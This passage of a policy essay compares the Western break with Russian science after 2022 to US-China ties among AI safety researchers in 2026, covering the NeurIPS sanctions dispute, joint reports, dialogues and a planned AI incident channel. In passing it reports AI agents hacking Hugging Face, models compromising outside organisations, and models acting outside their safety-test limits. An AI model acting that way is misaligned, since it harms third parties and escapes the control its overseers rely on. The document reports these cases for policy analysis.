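These rules cover unions and congresses, but not laboratories that answer to governments. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, worked with Soviet institutes throughout the Cold War. In the early 1990s, however, it applied a United Nations embargo to Serbia and Montenegro by shutting down computer links, stopping visits and ending all cooperation with their institutes. Russia can veto Security Council sanctions, so there was no such mandate in 2022 and each institution had to decide for itself.

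### Two Russian letters

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Russian scientists and science journalists quickly signed an open letter against the war. By 7 March it had nearly 8,000 signatures, according to *European University Association suspends Russian members over pro-war statement* (2022), a report by the research policy news service Science|Business. *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (Orlova, 2026) puts the total at over 9,000. Orlova runs T-invariant, a media project for Russian academics at home and abroad.

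Signing soon became more dangerous. In early March Russia passed a law that made spreading "fake" news about the military punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The website that had published the letter then took down the text but left the names visible. Orlova reports that in 2026 officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, were still pressing signatories to withdraw their signatures by threatening them with dismissal and prosecution.

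The Russian Union of Rectors published the opposite view on 4 March. Its president, Viktor Sadovnichii, the rector of Moscow State University, signed the statement with dozens of other rectors. They said it was very important to support the army and the president, and that teaching students patriotism was their "fundamental duty". They also repeated the government's aim of "demilitarisation and denazification", according to *Senior European figures call Russian rectors' statement "deeply wrong"* in Research Professional News.

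It is unclear how freely the rectors signed. Two days earlier, they had issued a much milder appeal to keep international research open. Alexander Nozik, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, noticed that the rectors did not publicise the second statement themselves, and speculated that someone had drafted it for them. Kurt Deketelaere, who headed a league of European research universities, doubted that anyone had consulted them. But the head of St Petersburg's polytechnic university had already backed the invasion in a statement of his own.

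The balance of signatures for and against the war was very different from 1914, when Nicolai's reply to the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three had only four signatories. The gap between four and several thousand is too large to be explained by the ease of signing a letter online rather than by wartime post. The Manifesto's signatories were also famous researchers who used their personal reputations to persuade foreign readers, whereas the rectors were administrators in a state-controlled system. Foreign institutions therefore knew from the first days that many Russian scientists opposed the war, and that those speaking for the universities might be acting under pressure.

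### What institutions did

Germany moved first. On 25 February 2022, its research ministry (BMBF) froze all current and planned activities with Russia, while conceding that the cooperation was "fundamentally in the interests of both sides" (notice in BMBF, *Successful projects with the Russian Federation and Belarus*, 2022). The same day, the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany, which includes the country's main science organisations, such as the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation, issued a joint statement, *Solidarity with partners in Ukraine* (2022). The Alliance recommended freezing cooperation with Russian state institutions and companies until further notice, keeping German research money out of Russia and holding no joint events, but left the final decision to each member.

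DESY, a particle physics laboratory in Hamburg, went further than most. It banned joint publications with scientists from the sanctioned institutions and told its staff not to attend conferences where such scientists were present.

Other governments followed. The European Commission stopped signing research contracts with Russian bodies in March and ended the participation of Russian state institutions in April. In June the White House told federal agencies to wind down research cooperation with the Russian government. Orlova counts 55 Russian research and educational organisations on at least one Western sanctions list by April 2026.

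CERN acted more slowly. In June 2022 its council announced that it did not intend to renew its agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024. It confirmed this at the end of 2023, and the last agreement with Russia ended in November 2024. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) records that CERN kept working, under restrictions, with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, because it is an international organisation. Orlova, however, describes the end of the agreements as the end of all cooperation.

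The CERN experiments had stopped publishing papers because their members could not agree on how to list Russian authors. In February 2023, after many rounds of secret voting, they kept the authors' names but replaced the names of Russian institutes with a phrase about an unnamed institute that had an agreement with CERN. Two other large experiments, Belle II and BaBar, dropped everyone's affiliation and identified authors by a personal number.

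The International Mathematical Union had planned to hold its congress in St Petersburg in July 2022. It moved the congress online and held the prize ceremony in Helsinki, though Orlova incorrectly writes that it cancelled the congress. Russian mathematicians could still take part as individuals, which Germans could not do at the 1920 congress in Strasbourg.

Some bodies punished the people or institutions behind the rectors' statement. The European University Association says it suspended 12 Russian universities on 7 March and had suspended 14 by 22 March. It advised its other members to judge existing projects case by case, because many Russian academics had spoken out at great personal risk. Academia Europaea, a learned society, unanimously suspended Sadovnichii (*Statement from the AE Board of Trustees*, 2022).

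The International Science Council and IUPAP kept their Russian members. IUPAP also let Russian and Belarusian physicists name the union as their affiliation at conferences, so that organisers could admit them without listing a Russian institute. This option was open only to physicists who were "not actively supporting war" and who accepted democratic ways of resolving conflicts. That condition is a mild political test, which is in tension with a rule against judging scientists by where they work. It may also put physicists at risk when they return home.

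Most journals continued to accept Russian papers, despite a Ukrainian appeal to reject them. Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023) found only one, the *Journal of Molecular Structure*, that openly banned authors with Russian affiliations, though some Russian academics complained of unofficial refusals. But about 15 large publishers stopped selling journals to Russia in the spring of 2022. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that the country lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based research. This figure doesn't account for free articles or what Russians can read through Chinese partners.

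### How much contact fell

Russian output in the Scopus database fell by almost a fifth in 2022, the first drop in 16 years, as The Moscow Times (2024) reported. To find out whether foreigners had turned away, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science*, examined papers in another database, Web of Science, from 2000 to 2023. One of their measures compares two shares:

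relative intensity = (Germany's share of Russia's collaborations) ÷ (Germany's share of all collaborations that do not involve Russia)

The strength of a country's scientific ties with Russia can be measured by dividing its share of Russia's collaborations by its share of everyone else's. If Germany had 10% of Russia's collaborations and 5% of everyone else's, the result would be 2. By this measure, Russia's ties with Germany weakened after 2022, while those with China and India kept strengthening. The share of Russian papers with a foreign co-author stayed fairly stable even as the total number of papers fell steeply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the decline had mostly domestic causes, namely repression and emigration.

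This conclusion goes beyond their data. If the share is stable and the total falls by a fifth, the number of joint papers also falls by about a fifth. Sanctions can reduce purely Russian work too, for instance by cutting off equipment. In a survey of Russian scientists described in CISRus' *Confrontation or Obscurity?* (2024), almost a quarter said that losing international cooperation had not affected them at all, and nearly another quarter called the effect insignificant. Respondents found the loss of equipment, chemicals and software more painful. The survey overrepresented natural scientists, who depend most on such supplies.

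Particle physics is the exception in Zhang and colleagues' data, with joint papers falling sharply. Russia had ranked between fifth and seventh among the countries publishing with CERN, then dropped to eighth in 2022 and sixteenth in 2023. These rankings may overstate the decline in collaboration, because the experiments removed Russian institutes from their author lists in February 2023, and a database that sorts papers by institute would then miss Russians who were still co-authors.

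Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, used the open database OpenAlex and left out papers with more than 100 authors, which largely avoids this problem. Among scholars who stayed in Russia, partners in Western and Northern Europe made up 40.7% of international collaborations in 2013, 35.0% in 2021 and 30.0% in 2023. That share fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year before 2021 and 2.5 a year afterwards. The share for East and South-East Asia, chiefly China, rose from 5.5% in 2013 to 12.6% in 2023.

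Ding's estimates of emigration are less convincing. Ding finds a sudden jump in departures in 2022 and a steeper trend afterwards, but estimates both from only two years of data. Ding defines a departed scholar as one whose papers from 2014 onwards all carry foreign addresses. Taken literally, this excludes anyone who published from Russia in 2018 and left in 2022. Ding warns against treating the results as definitive causal effects. Orlova cites estimates of 6,000 to 10,000 departures.

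The turn to China is also smaller than the percentages suggest, because China's share grew mainly as Russia published less with everyone else. Orlova reports that Chinese co-authors had a 22% share of Russia's joint publications in Scopus by 2026, the largest of any country. But the two countries published 3,538 joint papers in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, though Science|Business expected the second figure to rise by a few hundred (*China becomes Russia’s biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties*).

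The largest fall was in conference papers. Those with a Russia-based author dropped from about 35,000 in 2021 to 20,000 in 2022 and 10,597 in the first ten and a half months of 2023. Visas, indirect flights and blocked bank cards made travel harder. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because Russian universities had used conference papers to inflate their publication counts, and a funding programme launched in 2021 rewarded only journal articles.

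*The academic cost of international conflict* (Sánchez Bachiller, 2025) has the most careful design. Sánchez Bachiller studied economists because they need no laboratories. He took papers published before 2022 with at least one author in Russia and compared their citations with those of other papers in the same journal issue. After the invasion, the Russian papers received about 6% fewer citations than expected. The gap reached about 13% in 2023 and had closed by 2024.

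Nearly all of the drop in citations came from papers with an author in Russia. Citations from these papers fell by about 40%, while citations from the rest of the world fell by about 2%, too little to distinguish from zero. Iaria and colleagues found much the same for the First World War, when scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar papers.

Sánchez Bachiller then matched 1,266 economists in Russia with similar economists elsewhere. Those in Russia published about 9% fewer journal papers. The estimated fall in their other work, such as working papers and books, was also about 9%, but it had a much wider margin of error and was not statistically significant. He argues from this that they were as productive as before but had trouble getting into international journals. But they may simply have been producing less, since the two estimates are similar and their total output fell by 14%.

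### The argument over boycotts

Ukrainian scientists have called for a boycott of all Russian academia because they see it as part of the state. They asked colleagues to stop publishing with authors at Russian institutions, and even to leave the room when those authors speak. *Science vs Propaganda* (2024), a note from Sumy State University in Ukraine, makes the more specific complaint that Russia uses journals and research databases to legitimise its seizure of Ukrainian territory. Editors could deal with this by correcting authors' addresses and rejecting propaganda, without banning anyone.

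When the European Union announced its sanctions, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said they should erode Russia's economic base and end its hopes of modernising. Orlova, who opposes the war, thinks the scientific measures mostly harmed the wrong people. She writes that the state and China partly made up the losses in science and engineering, while sociologists, historians and economists lost most of their Western contacts. As a result, she says, the outside world learns less about Russia. Her claim that the natural sciences did not weaken is too strong, given the equipment shortages and Ding's finding that work in nuclear physics and materials science declined. But those losses are not evidence that Russia's army suffered.

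Opponents of exclusion argue that it puts no pressure on the Kremlin and punishes people who share the West's view of the war. The physicist Alexander Glazov, writing in the collection by Albrecht and colleagues, adds that the risk of leaking military technology is small, because Russians on military projects do not publish in open journals. But Anatoly Maslov worked on hypersonic missiles and also spoke at international conferences. Russia put him on trial for treason in 2023.

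Götz Neuneck of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival states have discussed arms control since the Cold War, makes a narrower case. He accepts Western institutions' freeze on official ties with bodies that openly support the war, but wants confidential talks to continue and the freeze to end quickly when conditions allow. *Sanctions against russian science* (Plastun, Vorontsova and Makarenko, 2024) prints the country's name in lower case throughout, yet it too sets out arguments on both sides.

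The strongest argument for a boycott is that scientists owe it to their Ukrainian colleagues, whether or not it shortens the war. This argument supports refusing to work with a university whose rector endorsed the invasion much more than it supports shunning a physicist who signed the letter against it. The usual argument for keeping contact, that Russian scientists might change their country from within, also looks weak, because thousands of them protested in the first days of the invasion and the government responded with prosecutions.

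### Compared with 1914 to 1926

The rectors' statement hardened opinion abroad, much as the manifesto had. Rik Van de Walle, the rector of Ghent University in Belgium, had led calls to keep working with Russia, but after the statement appeared he began to consider suspending ties with the universities behind it. Ukraine took the hardest line, as Belgium had after the First World War. Excluded Russian scientists looked for partners elsewhere, just as German scientists had turned to Soviet Russia.

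In 1925 the politicians who agreed the Locarno treaties were more willing to reconcile than many academies were, whereas in 2022 governments led the break and many scientific bodies held back. No organisation controlled membership centrally as the IRC once had, and most measures applied to institutions rather than to Russians as such. Less science was also at stake, since Germany was one of the leading scientific countries in 1914, while Russia produced about 2% of the articles in Web of Science in 2014. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Western bodies cut ties most readily where they could do without Russia, as in particle physics, and kept them where they needed it, as on the International Space Station.

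The comparison with the postwar boycott of 1919 is also premature, because the war in Ukraine was still going on, in its fifth year, when Orlova wrote. The sanctions so far correspond to the breaks in scientific relations from 1914 to 1918, and nobody yet knows what Western academies will do once the fighting stops.

The Russian state runs its own form of counter-boycott. By May 2026 it had declared at least 18 Western universities and academic programmes "undesirable", including Stanford, Yale and Berkeley, and anyone who works for them risks prison. Under a law of June 2025, foreigners may join certain kinds of research only with the approval of the FSB, the security service. The German academies chose to stay away after 1926, whereas a Russian scientist who wants to return may need the FSB's permission, even if every Western institution lifts its restrictions.

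## Ties between AI safety researchers in rival states in 2026

Western laboratories could cut ties with Russia partly because they could do without it. Cutting ties would be harder in AI, because the United States and China make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two countries were at peace in December 2026.

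AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Others try to make models act as their developers intend, or to detect when they do not. Some work at universities, charities and government institutes, but many work for the companies that build the models, because outsiders can rarely study the inside of a model that its maker keeps private.

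### Papers and open-weight models

Safety researchers learn about each other's work mostly by reading it. They usually post papers free online before a conference or journal accepts them, so someone in Beijing can read a Californian result the day it appears.

Open-weight models are a newer kind of tie. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download the model, run it and study its internals. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish many of the strongest ones and pay for the training themselves. An American safety researcher can study these models without asking anyone in China. In 2025, the US government's AI testing centre tested DeepSeek's models and reported that agents built on them were far easier to hijack than agents built on American models.

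Access to models is unequal. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China, so Chinese safety researchers can read about these models but mostly cannot test them.

### Joint reports and dialogues

The International AI Safety Report is the closest the field has to a shared account of the evidence. Governments agreed to create it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts write or advise on it, with a panel nominated by governments. China backed the second full edition, in February 2026. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, declined to, although American researchers still worked on it.

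The Singapore Consensus is a non-binding list of research priorities. More than a hundred researchers from 11 countries, including staff of American AI companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore in April 2025 to draw it up. They sorted the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems already in use. They argued that rivals could share some of this work without giving up an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share information about safety.

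Track-two dialogues are meetings of researchers and former officials from rival states who do not speak for their governments. The best known in this field are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bengio convenes with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Participants met in England, Beijing, Venice and, in July 2025, Shanghai. In Beijing in 2024 they proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a Tsinghua research centre have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

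Government AI institutes test models and develop ways to measure their risks. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, formed a network of these institutes in 2024, and the institutes have since run joint tests. China has never been a member. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing institutions that began presenting itself abroad in 2025.

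| Tie | Host | Who pays | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain's AI Security Institute | British government | Yes, with Beijing's backing in 2026 |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government | Singapore's government | Yes, at the 2025 meeting |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, with local partners | Charitable donors | Yes, including two of the four convenors |
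| Network of government AI institutes | Member governments | Member governments | No |
| NeurIPS conference | A foundation in California | Registration fees and company sponsors | Yes, against official Chinese discouragement since March 2026 |

The ties are less sturdy than they look in the table, because they rely on the same few people. Bengio chairs the report, convenes the dialogues and helped to organise the Singapore meeting, and Yao and Zhang have advised on the report. Before 1914 the physicists' Solvay conferences relied on a similarly small circle, but chemists and astronomers also had routine services that worked whoever was in charge. AI safety has little like this apart from free papers and downloadable models.

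### The NeurIPS dispute, 23 to 27 March 2026

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest AI conferences, and safety researchers present much of their work there. Submissions grew from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025. According to an analysis cited by The Wire China, by 2025 China had overtaken the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor.

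On Monday 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published the handbook for that year's conference. It barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury. NeurIPS had previously applied only the Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals", with whom Americans may do almost no business. The search tool also covers weaker measures, including one that only forbids Americans to trade in the shares of certain Chinese companies, such as Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. Under the handbook's wording, researchers at these companies could no longer submit papers.

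Protests came from outside China too. On Thursday the 26th, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review papers for the conference. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that she had no tie to any listed institution but thought the rule absurd. The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

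On Friday CAST went further and stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It would instead spend the money on domestic conferences, or on international ones that respected Chinese academics' rights. The China Computer Federation also called for a boycott. Soon after CAST's announcement, NeurIPS withdrew the rule and apologised, according to Reuters reporter Baptista.

NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. This is plausible, because it went back to its earlier rule, which matched those of the main computing societies. But the boycott probably hastened the correction. The organisers had let the handbook stand for most of a week, and they had a strong reason to end the boycott because the conference gets more papers from China than from anywhere else.

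Accounts differ on which list the new rule applied. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, writes that it was the specially designated nationals list and that about 873 Chinese entities were on it. Baptista and the organisers say the old, narrower rule used that list. They are more likely to be right, since NeurIPS went back to that list. But if Tang's number is correct for it, hundreds of Chinese entities were still barred after the apology, even if few of them do AI research.

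NeurIPS dropped its rule after four days, whereas the International Research Council took seven years to repeal its exclusion clause. Even after the reversal, CAST refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had helped to run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. National bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive.

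The German academies also stayed away after the International Research Council (IRC) invited them, but they did so against their government's wishes. Chinese researchers in 2026 faced pressure from a body with official backing, and those who wanted to submit had to weigh the benefit of a paper at a famous conference against how their employers might judge it.

Some Chinese researchers kept working with NeurIPS. The organising committee for the December conference included Yisen Wang of Peking University, a tutorial chair, and a member from the Chinese company Ant Group. The main meeting was due to open in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from the 9th. A few committee members are weak evidence of what thousands of authors did, and many Chinese researchers could have submitted work without publicising it. Comparing the number of accepted papers from each country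 with the 2025 figures would show how far the boycott held.

### How often Americans and Chinese write together

The Wire China also reports a study by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. She found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019, that the share of papers with authors from both countries has been falling, and that research networks are forming a separate cluster around each country.

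The share of joint papers can fall even if just as many people work together. If the two countries publish 10,000 papers, 1,000 of them joint, and their total then doubles while the joint papers stay at 1,000, the share drops from 10% to 5%. Something like this has been happening, because Chinese output has grown very fast. Scott Delman, director of the Association for Computing Machinery, says that authors in China were responsible for 40% of its 40,000 articles in 2025, double the 2020 level.

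Two other counts suggest a slowdown rather than a collapse. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found about four times as many joint US-Chinese papers in 2021 as in 2010, but the number grew by only about 2% in 2021. In January 2026 *Wired* counted 141 papers with authors from both countries among the 5,290 at NeurIPS 2025, a little under 3% and much the same as the year before. So Mengye Ren of New York University is too gloomy when he says there are "very few, if any" such collaborations, though he was describing only what he had seen himself.

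Ren also observed that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. This fear is harder to measure and may matter more. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that everyone overreacts to be on the safe side. Though his own research is public, he is careful with Chinese colleagues because he fears scrutiny. He also finds it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. American researchers blame visa restrictions and the memory of the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that began in Trump's first term and mostly pursued scholars of Chinese descent. These pressures began before the NeurIPS dispute and discourage contact without any formal ban.

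Comparable figures for AI safety alone do not seem to exist, partly because it is hard to decide what belongs to the field. A paper on making a model follow instructions could count as safety research or as product development. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of how much researchers depend on each other's work. Scientists in 1914 rarely wrote papers with foreigners, yet many relied on research from the other side. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania points out that Western researchers devised the basic design of today's models, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have since changed how others in the industry work. Citations between American and Chinese safety papers would be a better guide to how much each side would lose if cut off from the other's research.

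### The government talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no regular talks followed.

Interest in US-China dialogue on AI revived after April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model more capable of cyberattacks than any before it. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed to a new round of talks after the summit but announced few details. Lim and Kok say that the leaders discussed the idea of talks but did not formalise it. Both accounts fit an agreement in principle with no date or agenda.

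Former American officials gave Chow a reason for dialogue with China that had little to do with cooperation. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue lets Americans see where China is going, what its vulnerabilities are and "how to exploit it". If American officials treat the talks as a source of intelligence, their Chinese counterparts have good reason to say as little as possible.

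In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, known as distillation. China rejected the charge as groundless. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development for the sake of safety. The essay also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger. People who want cooperation on safety can therefore also want to stay ahead of China.

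On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent announced afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue and as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

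Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House published a fact sheet announcing a limited one, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese and American wording, which is almost identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again by or in November, and set up a channel for incidents.

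The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text, however, uses "AI".

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-Chinese mechanism made specifically for AI crises. He argued that it required the two sides only to recognise that both were vulnerable, not to trust each other. It would need named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and a procedure for emergencies. When EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) on 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

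The failure of an earlier direct line between the US and China is a reason to doubt that the planned AI channel would work. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by accident according to Washington, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI channel has a further difficulty, because the first people to notice an incident would probably work for a company. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to recognise what its agents were doing and tell Washington before Washington could warn anyone. Lim and Kok report that the plan so far leaves out private companies.

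On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest account of the talks' purpose. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is the part of the talks closest to AI safety research. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to keep the American lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department also further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

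Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only "major" ones. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes Xi's position more broadly, saying he wanted closer coordination on AI's security risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that by the end of the month neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

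It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting or became part of the summit. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The dialogue began within the trade consultations, so it may depend on how trade goes, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

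### Who could cut these ties

Of these ties, NeurIPS is the one the US government could cut most easily. The foundation that runs the conference must obey American sanctions wherever the conference is held, so the choice of Australia for the main event did not protect Chinese authors in March. If the Treasury put Tsinghua on its strictest sanctions list, NeurIPS would have to refuse papers from Tsinghua. The Treasury can also loosen its rules for science, as it did in 2004 when it dropped a ruling that would have required journals to ask permission to edit papers from countries under embargo.

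Beijing can restrict these ties more quietly. CAST made NeurIPS papers count for less in Chinese careers without needing a law. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The government could also order companies to stop publishing model weights. People abroad would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date.

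Many safety researchers would have little say in whether these ties continued during a war, because their employers work for governments. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Chinese colleagues would most want to hear from some of the staff who test these companies' models for dangerous abilities, but in a war that work would come under military secrecy first.

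The joint reports depend on governments more directly. Britain, an American ally, houses and pays for the International AI Safety Report, and Beijing decides whether China has a place on its panel. The International Dialogues don't need governments to nominate participants, but their organisers must obey sanctions law, and Yao and Zhang teach at a state university. Of the governments that host the meetings and reports in the table, only Singapore's has no defence treaty with Washington or Beijing.

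## What the precedent implies for AI safety research in a major war

The history from 1914 to 1931 suggests that a war between the United States and China would cut most ties between their AI safety researchers, and that rebuilding them would take years after the fighting stopped. The argument rests on five premises:

1. In a major war, most researchers side with their own state.
2. War work makes open knowledge secret.
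3. Collective public statements deepen the split.
4. The winners write the losers' exclusion into scientific institutions.
5. Repair comes years after peace does.

Applying the premises to AI safety is an inference, because the historians who documented these patterns were not writing about AI. Each judgement below about how well the premises hold is also an inference.

### Do the premises hold?

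In 1914 thousands of German professors publicly backed their army, and only four people signed Nicolai's reply. Russian scientists were much more divided in 2022, so AI researchers might not rally to their governments so readily. But many Russians who opposed the war still lost foreign partners, because laws, sanctions and employers decided what they could do. Safety researchers at a company with defence contracts would face similar limits whatever they thought of the war. Researchers born in China who work in American laboratories could also meet the kind of suspicion Arthur Schuster met in London.

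AI safety researchers have a reason to keep talking that the chemists of 1914 lacked, because American and Chinese AI systems could each harm the other country by accident. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several incidents from the summer of 2026. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three outside organisations in July. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University argues that the two countries have few other areas left for meaningful cooperation.

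The same danger can also push researchers towards their governments, since anyone who thinks the other side is careless will want their own side to stay ahead. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI say that national security requires the United States to protect its lead, but they also call for cooperation with China on safety. In a war, only the call to protect the lead would fit government policy.

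Secrecy is the premise that best fits AI, because it has already begun in peacetime. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Three days later the US government ordered restrictions on foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the government later lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic had also set up a project with some 150 organisations in 15 countries to protect their systems from attacks that Mythos made possible. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

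In 1914 governments had to recruit scientists from universities for war work. The people who test AI models for hacking skills or weapons knowledge already do work that an army would want.

Public statements are less certain to do much damage by themselves. The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three gave Allied scientists a grievance against named colleagues, but the invasion of Belgium had already broken off contact. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called for the United States to slow China's progress. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Even so, within two weeks the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. The risk would be greater in the first days of a war. AI researchers are used to signing open letters, as members of the Goethe League were in 1914, and a website can collect thousands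 of signatures before anyone checks the facts.

Winners can exclude losers only if the war has a winner. A war between two nuclear powers might end without one, or in a catastrophe that would make conference invitations unimportant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the United States goads China into a race, it could lose or provoke a conflict that turns nuclear.

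If the war had no clear winner, each side would more likely build up its own institutions. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, notes that some people in Washington see the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai, as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping. The network of government AI institutes already leaves China out, so after a war its members could keep China out without writing an exclusion clause.

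Scientific ties would probably recover slowly after a major war, though how slowly would depend on politics. The exclusion clause lasted almost seven years and the German academies stayed away for longer, whereas UNESCO admitted West Germany only six years after the Second World War, partly because its membership strengthened the Western side. The NeurIPS dispute showed that a boycott can outlast its cause even in peacetime. A seven-year delay would do more harm in AI than it did in chemistry, because AI changes faster. ChatGPT was only four years old in late 2026. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 15% on benchmark scores early in the year, and by only 3% after September.

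### What has changed since 1914

Enemy journals could take more than a year to arrive in 1917, while a paper posted online today reaches every country in minutes. Faster access would solve only part of the problem, since citations to the other camp stayed low in the early 1920s even though journals were arriving much sooner. A wartime government could also block foreign websites, and a company can decide not to publish a result.

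The role of companies may be the most important difference. Academies were slow and quarrelsome, but their members could argue and vote, and in July 1915 a narrow majority in Berlin voted to wait. A company's safety team has no such vote, and its managers can quickly stop it from publishing without giving a reason or keeping a record of the decision.

Open-weight models partly make up for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. If developers on the other side kept releasing such models, a researcher cut off from their laboratories could still download a fairly recent one to study, whereas scientists in 1917 had no similar way to obtain the enemy's equipment.

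A country that won decisively might also think it could do without the loser's research. The Allies thought something like this about German science in 1919, and were worse off for it. But a state with far more powerful AI than anyone else could perhaps automate much of the research, which no academy could do then.

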